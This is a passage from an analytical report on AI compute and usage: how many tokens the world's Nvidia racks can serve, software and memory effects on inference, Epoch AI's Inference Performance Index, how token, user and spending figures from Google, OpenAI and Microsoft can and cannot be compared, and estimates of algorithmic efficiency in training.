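### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, 3.4 million chips in all. The GB300 has 1.5 times the GB200's peak speed at 4 bits. At 400,000 tokens per second for each GB200 rack and up to 600,000 for each GB300, the total is at most 23 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to 20 billion. Longer inputs lower it sharply:

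| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Implied input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the top row to the bottom, but input and output together fall by a factor of less than 3, from 180 billion tokens to 64.5 billion. Output falls mostly because each output token comes with more input to process, and the rest of the decline is mainly due to attention. When the input is 16 times as long, the parameter arithmetic rises 16x but the attention arithmetic in prefill rises 256x, because 16 times as many tokens each attend to 16 times as many others. Anyone comparing a capacity estimate with actual use therefore has to check whether the usage figure includes input tokens.

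Epoch AI's totals count every rack sold as installed and used only to serve customers. If chips start running a quarter after they are sold, about 76% of them were running, and if research and training take half of those, the total falls from 20 billion to 7.6 billion. The totals also leave out other chips, since these racks held only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Scaling up in proportion would raise 20 billion to 50 billion, but the true figure would be lower than that because older chips are worse at inference relative to their peak speed.

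The number of tokens also depends on the size of the model. Judging by prices and a guess at profit margins, Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the same chips would produce fewer tokens from a leading closed model.

Epoch AI also assumes that every request is new. A coding agent resends the same long history at each step with a little added, and the operator can keep the cache from the previous step. If 127,000 of 128,000 input tokens are already in the cache, the rack can skip more than 98% of the prefill arithmetic. The figure of 500 million is therefore too low for agents whose operators have enough memory to keep those caches.

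### Better software on the same chips

New chips arrive about once a year, but software improves continuously, as Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) pointed out in *InferenceMAX™*, which launched the benchmark that became InferenceX. The calculations above already include some software gains. With 400 users, running the stages in turn takes 1,468 ms per batch. Overlapping them and adding speculative decoding cuts this to 520 to 600 ms, so the same rack produces 2.4 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

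Nvidia claims a much larger gain from Dynamo 1.0, free software it launched in March 2026. Dynamo runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, sends each request to chips that already hold its cache, and moves unused caches to cheaper storage. According to AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026), Nvidia says this raises the inference performance of its Blackwell chips by up to 7x, with no change to the hardware.

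This is a vendor's best case, and the size of such a gain depends on the starting point, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 20 billion by seven. In Epoch AI's calibration, arithmetic runs at 65% of its peak when it is the limit, so even perfect software can add only another 1.5x. With few users, one decoding step takes about 0.87 / 0.30 + 5 = 7.9 ms, about nine times the 0.87 ms it would take at full efficiency. A 7x gain is therefore plausible for a small number of users who want very fast answers, or for an operator whose old software lacked basic techniques such as overlapping.

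InferenceX allows independent before-and-after comparisons. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous tests across hundreds of chips, and SemiAnalysis repeats a test whenever the software, driver or model changes. Each result links to a public record of the exact software and settings. An analyst could isolate the effect of software by comparing results from two dates with the same chip, number of chips, model, number format, request length and speed per user. Speed per user is easy to forget, but changing the batch size alone can change throughput tenfold, as the rack example shows.

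Without such controls, differences in software can make a newer chip look worse than an older one. In the July snapshot from SemiAnalysis, at 75 tokens per second for each user, the best B300 result for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 247 tokens per second, slightly below the B200's 255. The B200 was running Nvidia's own serving software, TensorRT-LLM, while the B300 was running SGLang. At 100 tokens per second for each user, the B300 was ahead.

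Vendors' comparisons between chip generations have a similar problem. NVIDIA cites InferenceX data to claim that its GB300 racks produce up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as its older Hopper chips, but it credits both new hardware and new software, so the figure can't be used to measure the gain from either one alone.

### What peak speed leaves out

H100-equivalents leave out memory, so they are a poor guide to inference when memory is the limit. The GB300 and GB200 illustrate this because they differ in few ways. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit speed and 1.5 times the memory of a GB200 rack, but the same memory bandwidth. It costs 1.2 times as much to run per chip-hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. It should therefore produce 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as many tokens per dollar if arithmetic is the limit,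 but only 1 / 1.2 = 0.83 times as many if bandwidth is.

In the best measured result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 rack produced 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference mainly to memory capacity, which let the GB300 rack use an arrangement of prefill and decode chips that did not fit on the GB200 rack. Adding memory can therefore have no effect until a better arrangement fits and then make a large difference, which no specification would show.

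Too little memory limits how many users a chip can serve without long delays. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the H200 can compete with newer chips on cost when it serves DeepSeek V4 Pro to a few users. With more users, their caches no longer fit in its fast memory, so the server has to keep fetching them from slower memory, and the delays become unreasonable.

Agents need especially large caches. At 35 kilobytes per token, a session with 262,000 tokens of history needs 9.2 gigabytes of cache in Kimi K2.6. After storing the model, a GB200 rack has room for about 1,400 such sessions and a GB300 rack for about 2,200. If both racks are full and reach their peak memory bandwidth, each session gets 43 tokens per second on the GB200 and 28 on the GB300 without speculative decoding, and neither these speeds nor the session counts are calculated from peak FLOP/s.

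Some chips go much further in trading memory capacity for bandwidth. The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia announced in March 2026, keeps all of its data in 500 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, while a Rubin has 288 gigabytes. The LPU's bandwidth is 150 terabytes per second, compared with 22 for the Rubin. AI Central concludes that the LPU outperforms the Rubin sevenfold at decode, but this is true only for data that fits in the LPU's memory. Storing Kimi K2.6 would take 1,000 LPUs or two Rubins, and the cache for one long agent session would fill another 19 LPUs. Such chips make sense for very fast answers, and in systems where other chips handle the rest of the work. Better software may also let ordinary Nvidia chips compete with them, and an August 2026 article in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* examines whether a program called TileRT can make those chips fast enough.

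One rating can't rank chips for all tasks, because different tasks need different hardware. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the amount of arithmetic an agent needs for each byte of memory or bandwidth varies substantially with the task and the model, and argues for systems that combine several kinds of chips, memory and networks.

### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which its author, Jason Li, presents as a way to compare inference hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time, assuming each request has 262,000 tokens of history already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains that the result depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity,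 memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, and whether the chip supports low-precision numbers.

By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s. Epoch AI got its figure of 4.6x yearly growth in agentic capacity by applying the index to all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and by the second quarter of 2026. The figure's 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind designers sold, but not about whether the index measures the right thing. Peak 8-bit computing power rose 2.6x, so inference capacity per unit of that power rose about 1.8x.

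Most of the increase came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its agentic inference capacity. Blackwell chips thus provided about 2.7 times as much agentic inference capacity per unit of peak computing power as the other chips did on average. Google's TPU v7 accounted for another 14% of the capacity.

Growth of 4.6x is unlikely to last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in total capacity tends to fall toward growth in the capacity added. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's VR200, a Rubin chip, to be equivalent to 2.2 GB300s, a much smaller gain than the eightfold step from the H200 to the GB300.

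Epoch AI's model from May gave slower growth in the number of tokens the world could produce, 3.4x a year. It was based on growth of 3.4x in computing power and 4.1x in memory bandwidth, and the slower of the two eventually sets the limit. The May model also assumes that chips process every input from the beginning, which takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas the index assumes that nearly all of the input is in the cache, so memory matters more. The index therefore suits forecasts for long agent sessions, but it would probably overstate growth in capacity for short, unrelated questions.

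The index addresses the objection about memory fairly well but leaves out software, which may explain why Epoch AI's test with Kimi K3 on a GB300 gave only half the calculated output. If software reduces output by the same factor on every chip, the growth rate is unaffected. But if it is less mature on newer chips, as it often is soon after their release, actual capacity grew by less than 4.6x at first and will catch up as the software improves, without new hardware.

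The world total also leaves out chips with on-chip memory from makers that aren't in Epoch AI's sales data, such as Cerebras. Splitting prefill and decode between different chips is harder to account for, because adding up scores for individual chips doesn't measure how well they work together. Suppose chip A can do prefill for 100 requests a second or decode for 20, while chip B can do prefill for 10 or decode for 100 (invented figures). If each chip does both stages in turn, A completes 17 requests a second and B completes 9, for a total of 26. If A does all the prefill and B all the decode, and moving the caches between them takes no time, they complete 100 a second.

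Measuring whole systems avoids this difficulty. AgentX, a part of InferenceX, replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including their pauses, repeated histories and helper agents working in parallel. SemiAnalysis replaces the original text with synthetic text of the same length, and gives each conversation a unique opening so that a server can't score well by reusing the cache from an earlier replay. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, also replays agents' work and measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at a required speed. Both tests include software and the links between chips. But SemiAnalysis' list so far has chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI and none from Amazon or Huawei. Estimating a world total still requires modelling the systems no one has tested.

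## Measuring how much AI is used

Knowing what the world's chips could produce doesn't tell an analyst how much AI people actually use. That evidence comes from figures that AI companies choose to publish, from surveys, and from estimates built on both. The available measures count quite different things:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text, and usually images and sound, that models read and write | Who asked, how large the model was, whether the result was useful |
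| Requests | Times that a person or program called on a model | Length, which can be ten tokens or a hundred thousand |
| Active users | People who used a product at least once in a week or month | How much each of them used it |
| Spending | What customers paid | Free use, and companies' use of their own models |
| Surveys of firms | Share of firms that say they use AI | How much they use it, and any use that managers don't know about |

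The number of users and the number of requests can grow at very different rates. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to more than 900 million in a year, or about 2.25x, while its daily requests rose more than 7x. The average user was therefore making about three times as many requests.

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and later asked about use in any business function. A firm that uses AI only for marketing could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so joining the two series creates a jump that doesn't reflect a change in adoption. The survey also counts a firm once whether one employee uses AI or all of them do.

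### Google's monthly tokens

Google (2025) first reported its token volume at its developer conference in May 2025. It was processing over 480 trillion tokens a month across its products and APIs (the interfaces through which customers' own programs use its models), up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. Google announced a monthly total of 980 trillion in July 2025, and Pichai (2025) put it at more than 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) by October. The total passed 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026.

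| Interval | Tokens a month, trillions | Growth | Growth per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 to 480 | 49x | 49x | 2.1 |
| May to June 2025 | 480 to 980 | 2.0x | 5,200x | 1.0 |
| June to October 2025 | 980 to 1,300 | 1.3x | 2.3x | 9.8 |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 1,300 to 3,200 | 2.5x | 4.7x | 5.4 |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 to 3,200 | 6.7x | 6.7x | 4.4 |
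| June 2025 to May 2026 | 980 to 3,200 | 3.3x | 3.6x | 6.4 |
| May 2024 to May 2026 | 9.7 to 3,200 | 330x | 18x | 2.9 |

Depending on the period chosen, a writer can truthfully quote growth of either 3.6x or 18x a year from this series, which makes growth look modest or rapid. Moving the start from May to June 2025 cuts the yearly rate almost in half.

The yearly rate of 5,200x is absurd, and it depends on uncertain dates. The table assigns the 980 trillion tokens to June, following *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* from the news site The Decoder. But the 480 trillion figure came out during May, so it may describe April. If the two figures are two months apart, the yearly rate falls to 72x.

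Short intervals can also suggest a change of trend that doesn't last. In *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) calculated that Google's monthly token total had been rising by 250 trillion a month until July, but by only 107 trillion a month from July to October. Over the next seven months, it rose by an average of 271 trillion a month.

There seems to be no newer monthly total, but Google reports every quarter how many tokens customers process through its APIs:

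| Results for | API tokens per minute | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | Over 10 billion | 43% |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 60% |
| Q2 2026 | About 22 billion | 38% |
| Q3 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | 45% |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from Google's earnings call, as quoted by Tunguz, and the next two come from Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that growth in the latest quarter was 40%, which fits the table if 22 billion was rounded down and 32 billion was rounded up.

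Over the whole year, API tokens grew 4.6x, close to the annual rate of 4.7x at which Google's total grew between October 2025 and May 2026. Google's recent growth is therefore probably best estimated at 4 to 5x a year. At 32 billion tokens a minute, the APIs alone process 1.4 quadrillion a month, more than all of Google processed a year earlier. API tokens made up 24% of Google's total in October 2025 and 26% in May 2026. If they still make up about a quarter, the total is now between 5 and 6 quadrillion a month.

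Google doesn't say whether its total includes use by its own staff. Its internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, six times as many as in March. This would have been about 3% of the total, but the share could soon be large if internal use keeps growing at that rate.

### Why tokens grow faster than use

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that the 1.3 quadrillion figure is mostly for show. It said that token counts measure how much computing Google does, and are a poor measure of how much people use its AI or what they get from it.

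The article's main evidence was hidden reasoning. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and these count as tokens even though the user may never see them. According to Artificial Analysis, whose test The Decoder cites, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor. If a share s of requests moves to a model that uses 17 times as many tokens, and all requests were equally long before, the total grows by a factor of

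$$(1 - s) + 17s = 1 + 16s$$

The total doubles when s is 1/16, so Google's total could have doubled in mid-2025 with no extra requests if about 6% of requests had moved to the new model. Google hasn't published the breakdown that would test this possible explanation. The factor of 17 probably comes from benchmark questions, which need more reasoning than most of what people ask.

Agents multiply tokens in another way, by reading the same text again at every step. Suppose an agent starts with h tokens of instructions and code, and each of its n steps adds a tokens to the history. The input it processes is

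$$nh + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,a$$

If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step, a 100-step task takes 6.95 million input tokens, though only 120,000 tokens of the text are distinct. A 200-step task takes 23.9 million, or 3.4 times as many for twice the steps. About 98% of the input in the shorter task could come from the cache, which requires little computation. If a company counts cached tokens in full, its total can rise several times faster than its customers' work or its own computing load.

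A few people running agents can use as many tokens as a large company. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes a three-person team that ran 100 copies of Codex for 30 days. The agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, an average of 79,000 per request. At that rate, the team would use over 7 trillion tokens a year. As of May 2026, only about 375 Google Cloud customers had used more than 1 trillion tokens in the previous year.

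Some tokens don't reflect any decision to use AI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, many of whom only wanted a list of links. If each user triggered one summary a day, and each summary took 5,000 tokens including the web pages the model read (both figures are invented), the summaries would use 375 trillion tokens a month, or 12% of Google's total in May 2026.

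Google's token total is a poor measure of use, as The Decoder rightly says, but it is also a poor measure of computing load. Besides including the cached tokens, it mixes models of very different sizes, and a token from a model with 2 billion active parameters takes a hundredth of the arithmetic of one from a model with 200 billion. The Decoder also contrasts the total with Google's claim that a typical text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours. That figure leaves out images, long documents and agents, so analysts can't use it to convert Google's token total into electricity use.

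Still, some of the growth in tokens reflects real growth in use. The Gemini app's requests and Google's total tokens both rose about 7x in the year to May 2026. The two figures cover different things, so this doesn't prove that tokens per request stayed the same, but it would be a strange coincidence if use had grown little. Sometimes tokens grow more slowly than use. Queries to the Gemini app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, while Google's total tokens rose by a third from June to October.

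API tokens are better evidence than the total because customers pay for them and have a reason to avoid waste. The newsletter Interconnects argued in 2025 that use had been growing extremely fast even before reasoning models, which can lengthen an answer from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Analysts also estimate capacity in tokens, so it is hard to compare demand with supply without using them.

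### Which figures can be added together

OpenAI's API processes a similar number of tokens to Google's. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) put OpenAI's at about 8.6 trillion a day, or 6 billion a minute, when Google's most recent figure was 7 billion a minute. The OpenAI figure excludes ChatGPT, for which the company usually publishes weekly users instead of tokens. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini's 1 billion monthly users can't be added together, since many people use both. They also can't be compared directly, because a monthly count includes people who use the product only once or twice a month.

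Aubakirova and Midha's study mainly covers OpenRouter, in which their firm, a16z, has invested. They analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of requests that OpenRouter had passed to over 300 models. By late November 2025, OpenRouter was handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day. The data are valuable because they show what people use many competing models for. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so they may not resemble other users.

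Microsoft's published figures cover Foundry, through which its cloud customers use AI models. In April 2025 the company reported processing more than 100 trillion tokens for the quarter, five times as many as a year earlier (quoted in Tunguz, *We processed over 100t tokens this quarter*). Half of them, about 50 trillion, came in the last month, while the other two months averaged about 25 trillion each. The quarter's monthly average of about 33 trillion therefore understates usage in the last month.

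It is easy to confuse daily and monthly token figures. Tunguz (2025) gave Foundry's volume as 1.7 trillion tokens a month, but that was its daily volume, equivalent to 50 trillion a month. He therefore concluded that Google was processing 574 times as many tokens as Foundry. The correct ratio for his figures is about 20, or about 10 using spring 2025 figures for both companies. His conclusion that Microsoft's agents contributed less than 1% of the AI work on its cloud relied on the same error.

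Before adding such series together, an analyst has to check who counts each token:

| Series | What it covers | Adding it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Google's monthly total | Products and APIs | Already contains Google's API tokens |
| OpenAI's API | Requests from customers' programs | Can be added to Google's total |
| Microsoft Foundry | Models that Microsoft serves to its cloud customers | Probably can be added, even for OpenAI's models, because Microsoft runs them itself |
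| OpenRouter | Requests passed on to other companies | Already in those companies' totals |
| China's official daily count | Use across the country | Already contains Chinese companies' own figures |

For autumn 2025, Google's 1,300 trillion tokens a month, 260 trillion for OpenAI's API and at least 50 trillion for Foundry add up to about 1,600 trillion. The world total must have been much higher, because this sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Meta and all of China.

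Spending has the same double-counting problem. In an example from The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a customer pays $100 for Cursor, a programming tool. Cursor pays about $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI, which pays about $30 to a cloud company. The three companies' revenue adds up to about $190, although the customer spent only $100.

Exponential View avoids this by counting only what each company keeps. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* reports the firm's estimate that customers spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Of this, app makers kept $2.5 billion, model developers $5 billion and data-centre operators $22.5 billion. By June, spending had reached a yearly rate of $175 billion. At the 35% quarterly growth that Exponential View says had held for over a year, the rate would reach about $260 billion by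 October. The firm's estimate for October was $345 billion, so either growth sped up sharply or the two figures cover different things.

Spending can also be a poor measure of use. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Willison calculated that the tokens he had used in 30 days would have cost $2,180 at API prices, but he paid $200 for two subscriptions. The three-person team's $1.3 million bill would have been about $300,000 if the team had turned off a faster, more expensive mode.

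### Estimates of world demand

Estimates of the world's total token use differ by more than a factor of five, even though most of them date from about the same time:

| Estimate | Tokens per month | Google's 3.2 quadrillion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | 5.6 quadrillion | 57% |
| I/O Fund | 11 quadrillion | 29% |
| Exponential View, cited by Epoch AI in May 2026 | 13 quadrillion | 24% |
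| Exponential View, summary of its June 2026 report | Over 30 quadrillion | Under 11% |

The first two come from I/O Fund, an investors' blog that compares Goldman's estimate with its own. Unless Goldman excludes much of Google's search traffic, its figure seems low, because it leaves only 2.4 quadrillion for all other companies combined.

The two figures from Exponential View are also hard to reconcile. Epoch AI gives the firm's estimate as 40 quadrillion a quarter. A forum post about the firm's report, *The State of the AI Economy*, says volumes had passed 30 quadrillion a month, or more than 90 quadrillion a quarter. Perhaps the firm revised its method, or the post gives a quarterly figure as a monthly one.

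In a second approach, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's software engineers would use if they all used AI as heavily as those at two large companies. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Assuming 25 input tokens for every output token, that is about 0.9 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Assuming the same ratio, and that 80% of input tokens are charged at the lower price for cached tokens, Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

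There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a programmers' website, used AI every day. Multiplying the two gives 14.1 million people:

| Each of them uses as much as | Output tokens per day, each | Total per day | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average Meta employee | 0.9 million | 13 trillion | 150 million |
| An Apple engineer at the limit, using Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 71 trillion | 820 million |
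| An Apple engineer at the limit, using Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 353 trillion | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounds this to between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Before rounding, the top of the range is more than 25 times the bottom. Choosing the cheaper model accounts for a factor of 5, and the rest, a factor of about the same size, comes from comparing average use at Meta with a spending limit at Apple that engineers may seldom reach. Estimates of the number of engineers run from 20 to 50 million, and including that uncertainty would widen the range to between 100 million and 6.8 billion tokens per second.

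The calculation describes a hypothetical situation, since most engineers don't use AI as heavily as those at Meta or Apple. It also leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

Exponential View's figure of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter is about 5 billion per second, close to the top of Epoch AI's range. But the two may not be comparable, because Epoch AI's range counts only output tokens and Exponential View's figure may include input tokens, as Google's very likely does. If it does, a ratio of 8,000 input tokens to 1,000 output tokens would mean about 560 million output tokens per second. A ratio of 25,000 to 1,000 would mean about 190 million, close to the bottom of the range.

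Epoch AI concluded that demand was growing by around 10x a year, much faster than the 3.4x it estimated for the chips' capacity. It based the 10x on Exponential View's totals and on Google's growth over the previous year, but Google's own figures for that year give 6.7x. Demand would still outgrow capacity at that rate. From June 2025, however, Google's tokens grew at 3.6x a year, barely faster than capacity grew. The case for a growing shortage depends quite heavily on whether the doubling in mid-2025 belongs in the trend.

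Token use also understates demand when chips are scarce, because customers can't use tokens that companies lack the chips to produce. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still short of capacity, and Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. During a shortage, growth in tokens partly reflects how fast companies can install chips.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

AI use can grow much faster among people who have good models and few limits on using them. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. It estimated this by fitting trend lines whose slope can change at certain dates.

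The data come from OpenAI (2026), which ranked its researchers by how much they used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. According to Tunguz (2026), the median had been $14 in late March. The median therefore doubled about every four weeks for a little under five months, which agrees with Epoch AI's result.

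The growth wasn't steady. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $150 in June, which barely changed into July and then rose to close to $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model had a higher API price than its predecessor, some of the increase came from price, and the number of tokens grew less than the dollar amount.

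OpenAI doesn't pay API prices for its own models, so these amounts measure use rather than spending. Its researchers also get new models first and are unusually skilled at using them, so they are a poor sample of AI users in general. Even for them, the trend can't last long, because another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher's use to about $2.5 million a day.

OpenAI also measures agents' working time. In mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Measuring time avoids counting the same input again at every step, but a slow agent scores higher than a fast one that does the same job. Another measure is the length of the tasks people give agents. OpenAI estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. This is closer to measuring useful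 work, but it counts requested tasks even if Codex didn't complete them.

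## Measuring how much less compute a given capability needs to train

Counts of chips, FLOP or tokens don't show how good a model a given amount of compute can produce. That improves every year, as developers find better methods and better training data. Algorithmic efficiency expresses the improvement as a saving. If a certain level of performance took C₀ FLOP of training in a base year and takes Cₜ now, efficiency has risen by the factor

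$$A = \frac{C_0}{C_t}$$

Effective compute, the product of this factor and physical compute, is the amount that a developer would have needed, with the base year's methods, to train an equally good model:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C$$

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about 5x a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 15x a year if efficiency rises 3x a year, and 30x if efficiency rises 6x. Over three years, that compounds to about 3,400x and 27,000x. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from less than 2x to 60x, partly because they measure different things.

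### Retraining models to a fixed score

The most direct method is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the compute used. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was the score of AlexNet, a 2012 model whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test called ImageNet. They trained later designs until they matched this score. They calculated each design's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

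By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance, because it needed 22 times fewer passes over the training data and each pass took half as many FLOP. Training efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7x a year.

Small choices affect the measured gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. The choice of target also matters. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the gain looks small for an easy target, which old models could have reached with a little more compute, and enormous for a hard one, which an old model might need almost unlimited compute to reach. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a statistical estimate for ImageNet in which the required compute halves every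 9 months instead of 16, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, applied the retraining method to language models. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP each, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes. Because the two gains multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, and by that measure data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

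Going from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in six years. Multiplying the two separate gains, 12.0x and 3.7x, would give 44x, so they seem to overlap considerably, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Their largest runs used fifty million times less compute than Grok 4, and they expect some improvements to help only larger models. They also think careful data filtering may matter less for larger models, because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

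### Fitting a scaling law with time in it

Retraining is expensive at any realistic scale, so most estimates use results that developers have already published. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's number of parameters N, number of training tokens D, and loss L, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a standard text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

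$$L = L_0 + \frac{p}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{q}{D^{\beta}}$$

To include progress, they replaced N and D with effective values that grow over time t even when the real ones stay the same:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{ut}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{vt}$$

Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute is C × e^((u+v)t), and efficiency doubles every ln 2 / (u + v) years. The best-fitting values of u and v give a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grows 2.7x per year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. People usually quote this as 3x, and the range of 2 to 6x in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) seems to be the same interval, rounded.

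Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x. Ho and colleagues advise caution about this number because they did not observe a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good methods and data at any one time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Ho, describes this assumption as clearly false. It credits the researcher Parker Whitfill with showing that the error could be large in either direction, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval widens to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

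Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They fitted a similar regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with a separate term for each major developer's efficiency. Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5x between the first and last parts of this period. The midpoints of those parts are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5x. This is close to the older estimate, even though the data, benchmark and treatment of developers all differ.

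### Removing innovations one at a time

A regression can't show which innovations produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

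Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Together with the switch from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to Transformers, they reduced it by 7.9x. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7x, so the innovations overlap here too. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for mixtures of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x), but the total was still only 76x.

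To find out what might close the gap to 22,000x, they trained models of several sizes. The saving from the newer Transformer components was about the same at every size, but the saving from replacing LSTMs with Transformers grew. It was 7.9x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

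| Innovation | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x |
| Training smaller models on more data, known as Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x |
| All the other innovations | 2.6x |
| Total | About 3,360x |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total of 3,360x over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.1x a year. It is better to compare this rate with the 2.7x a year from the 2024 regression than to compare 3,360x with 22,000x, because the two totals cover different numbers of years.

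The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls it heroic to extend the results by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also reports a total of more than 20,000x at 10^23 FLOP, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, which shows how much the answer depends on the details. Researchers know much less about scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and better settings might have improved the large LSTMs, which would shrink the 352x. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which could account for much of the missing efficiency gain.

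### Inferring efficiency from a capability index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to compare models over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a capability score on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that the score S of a model trained with C FLOP is

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

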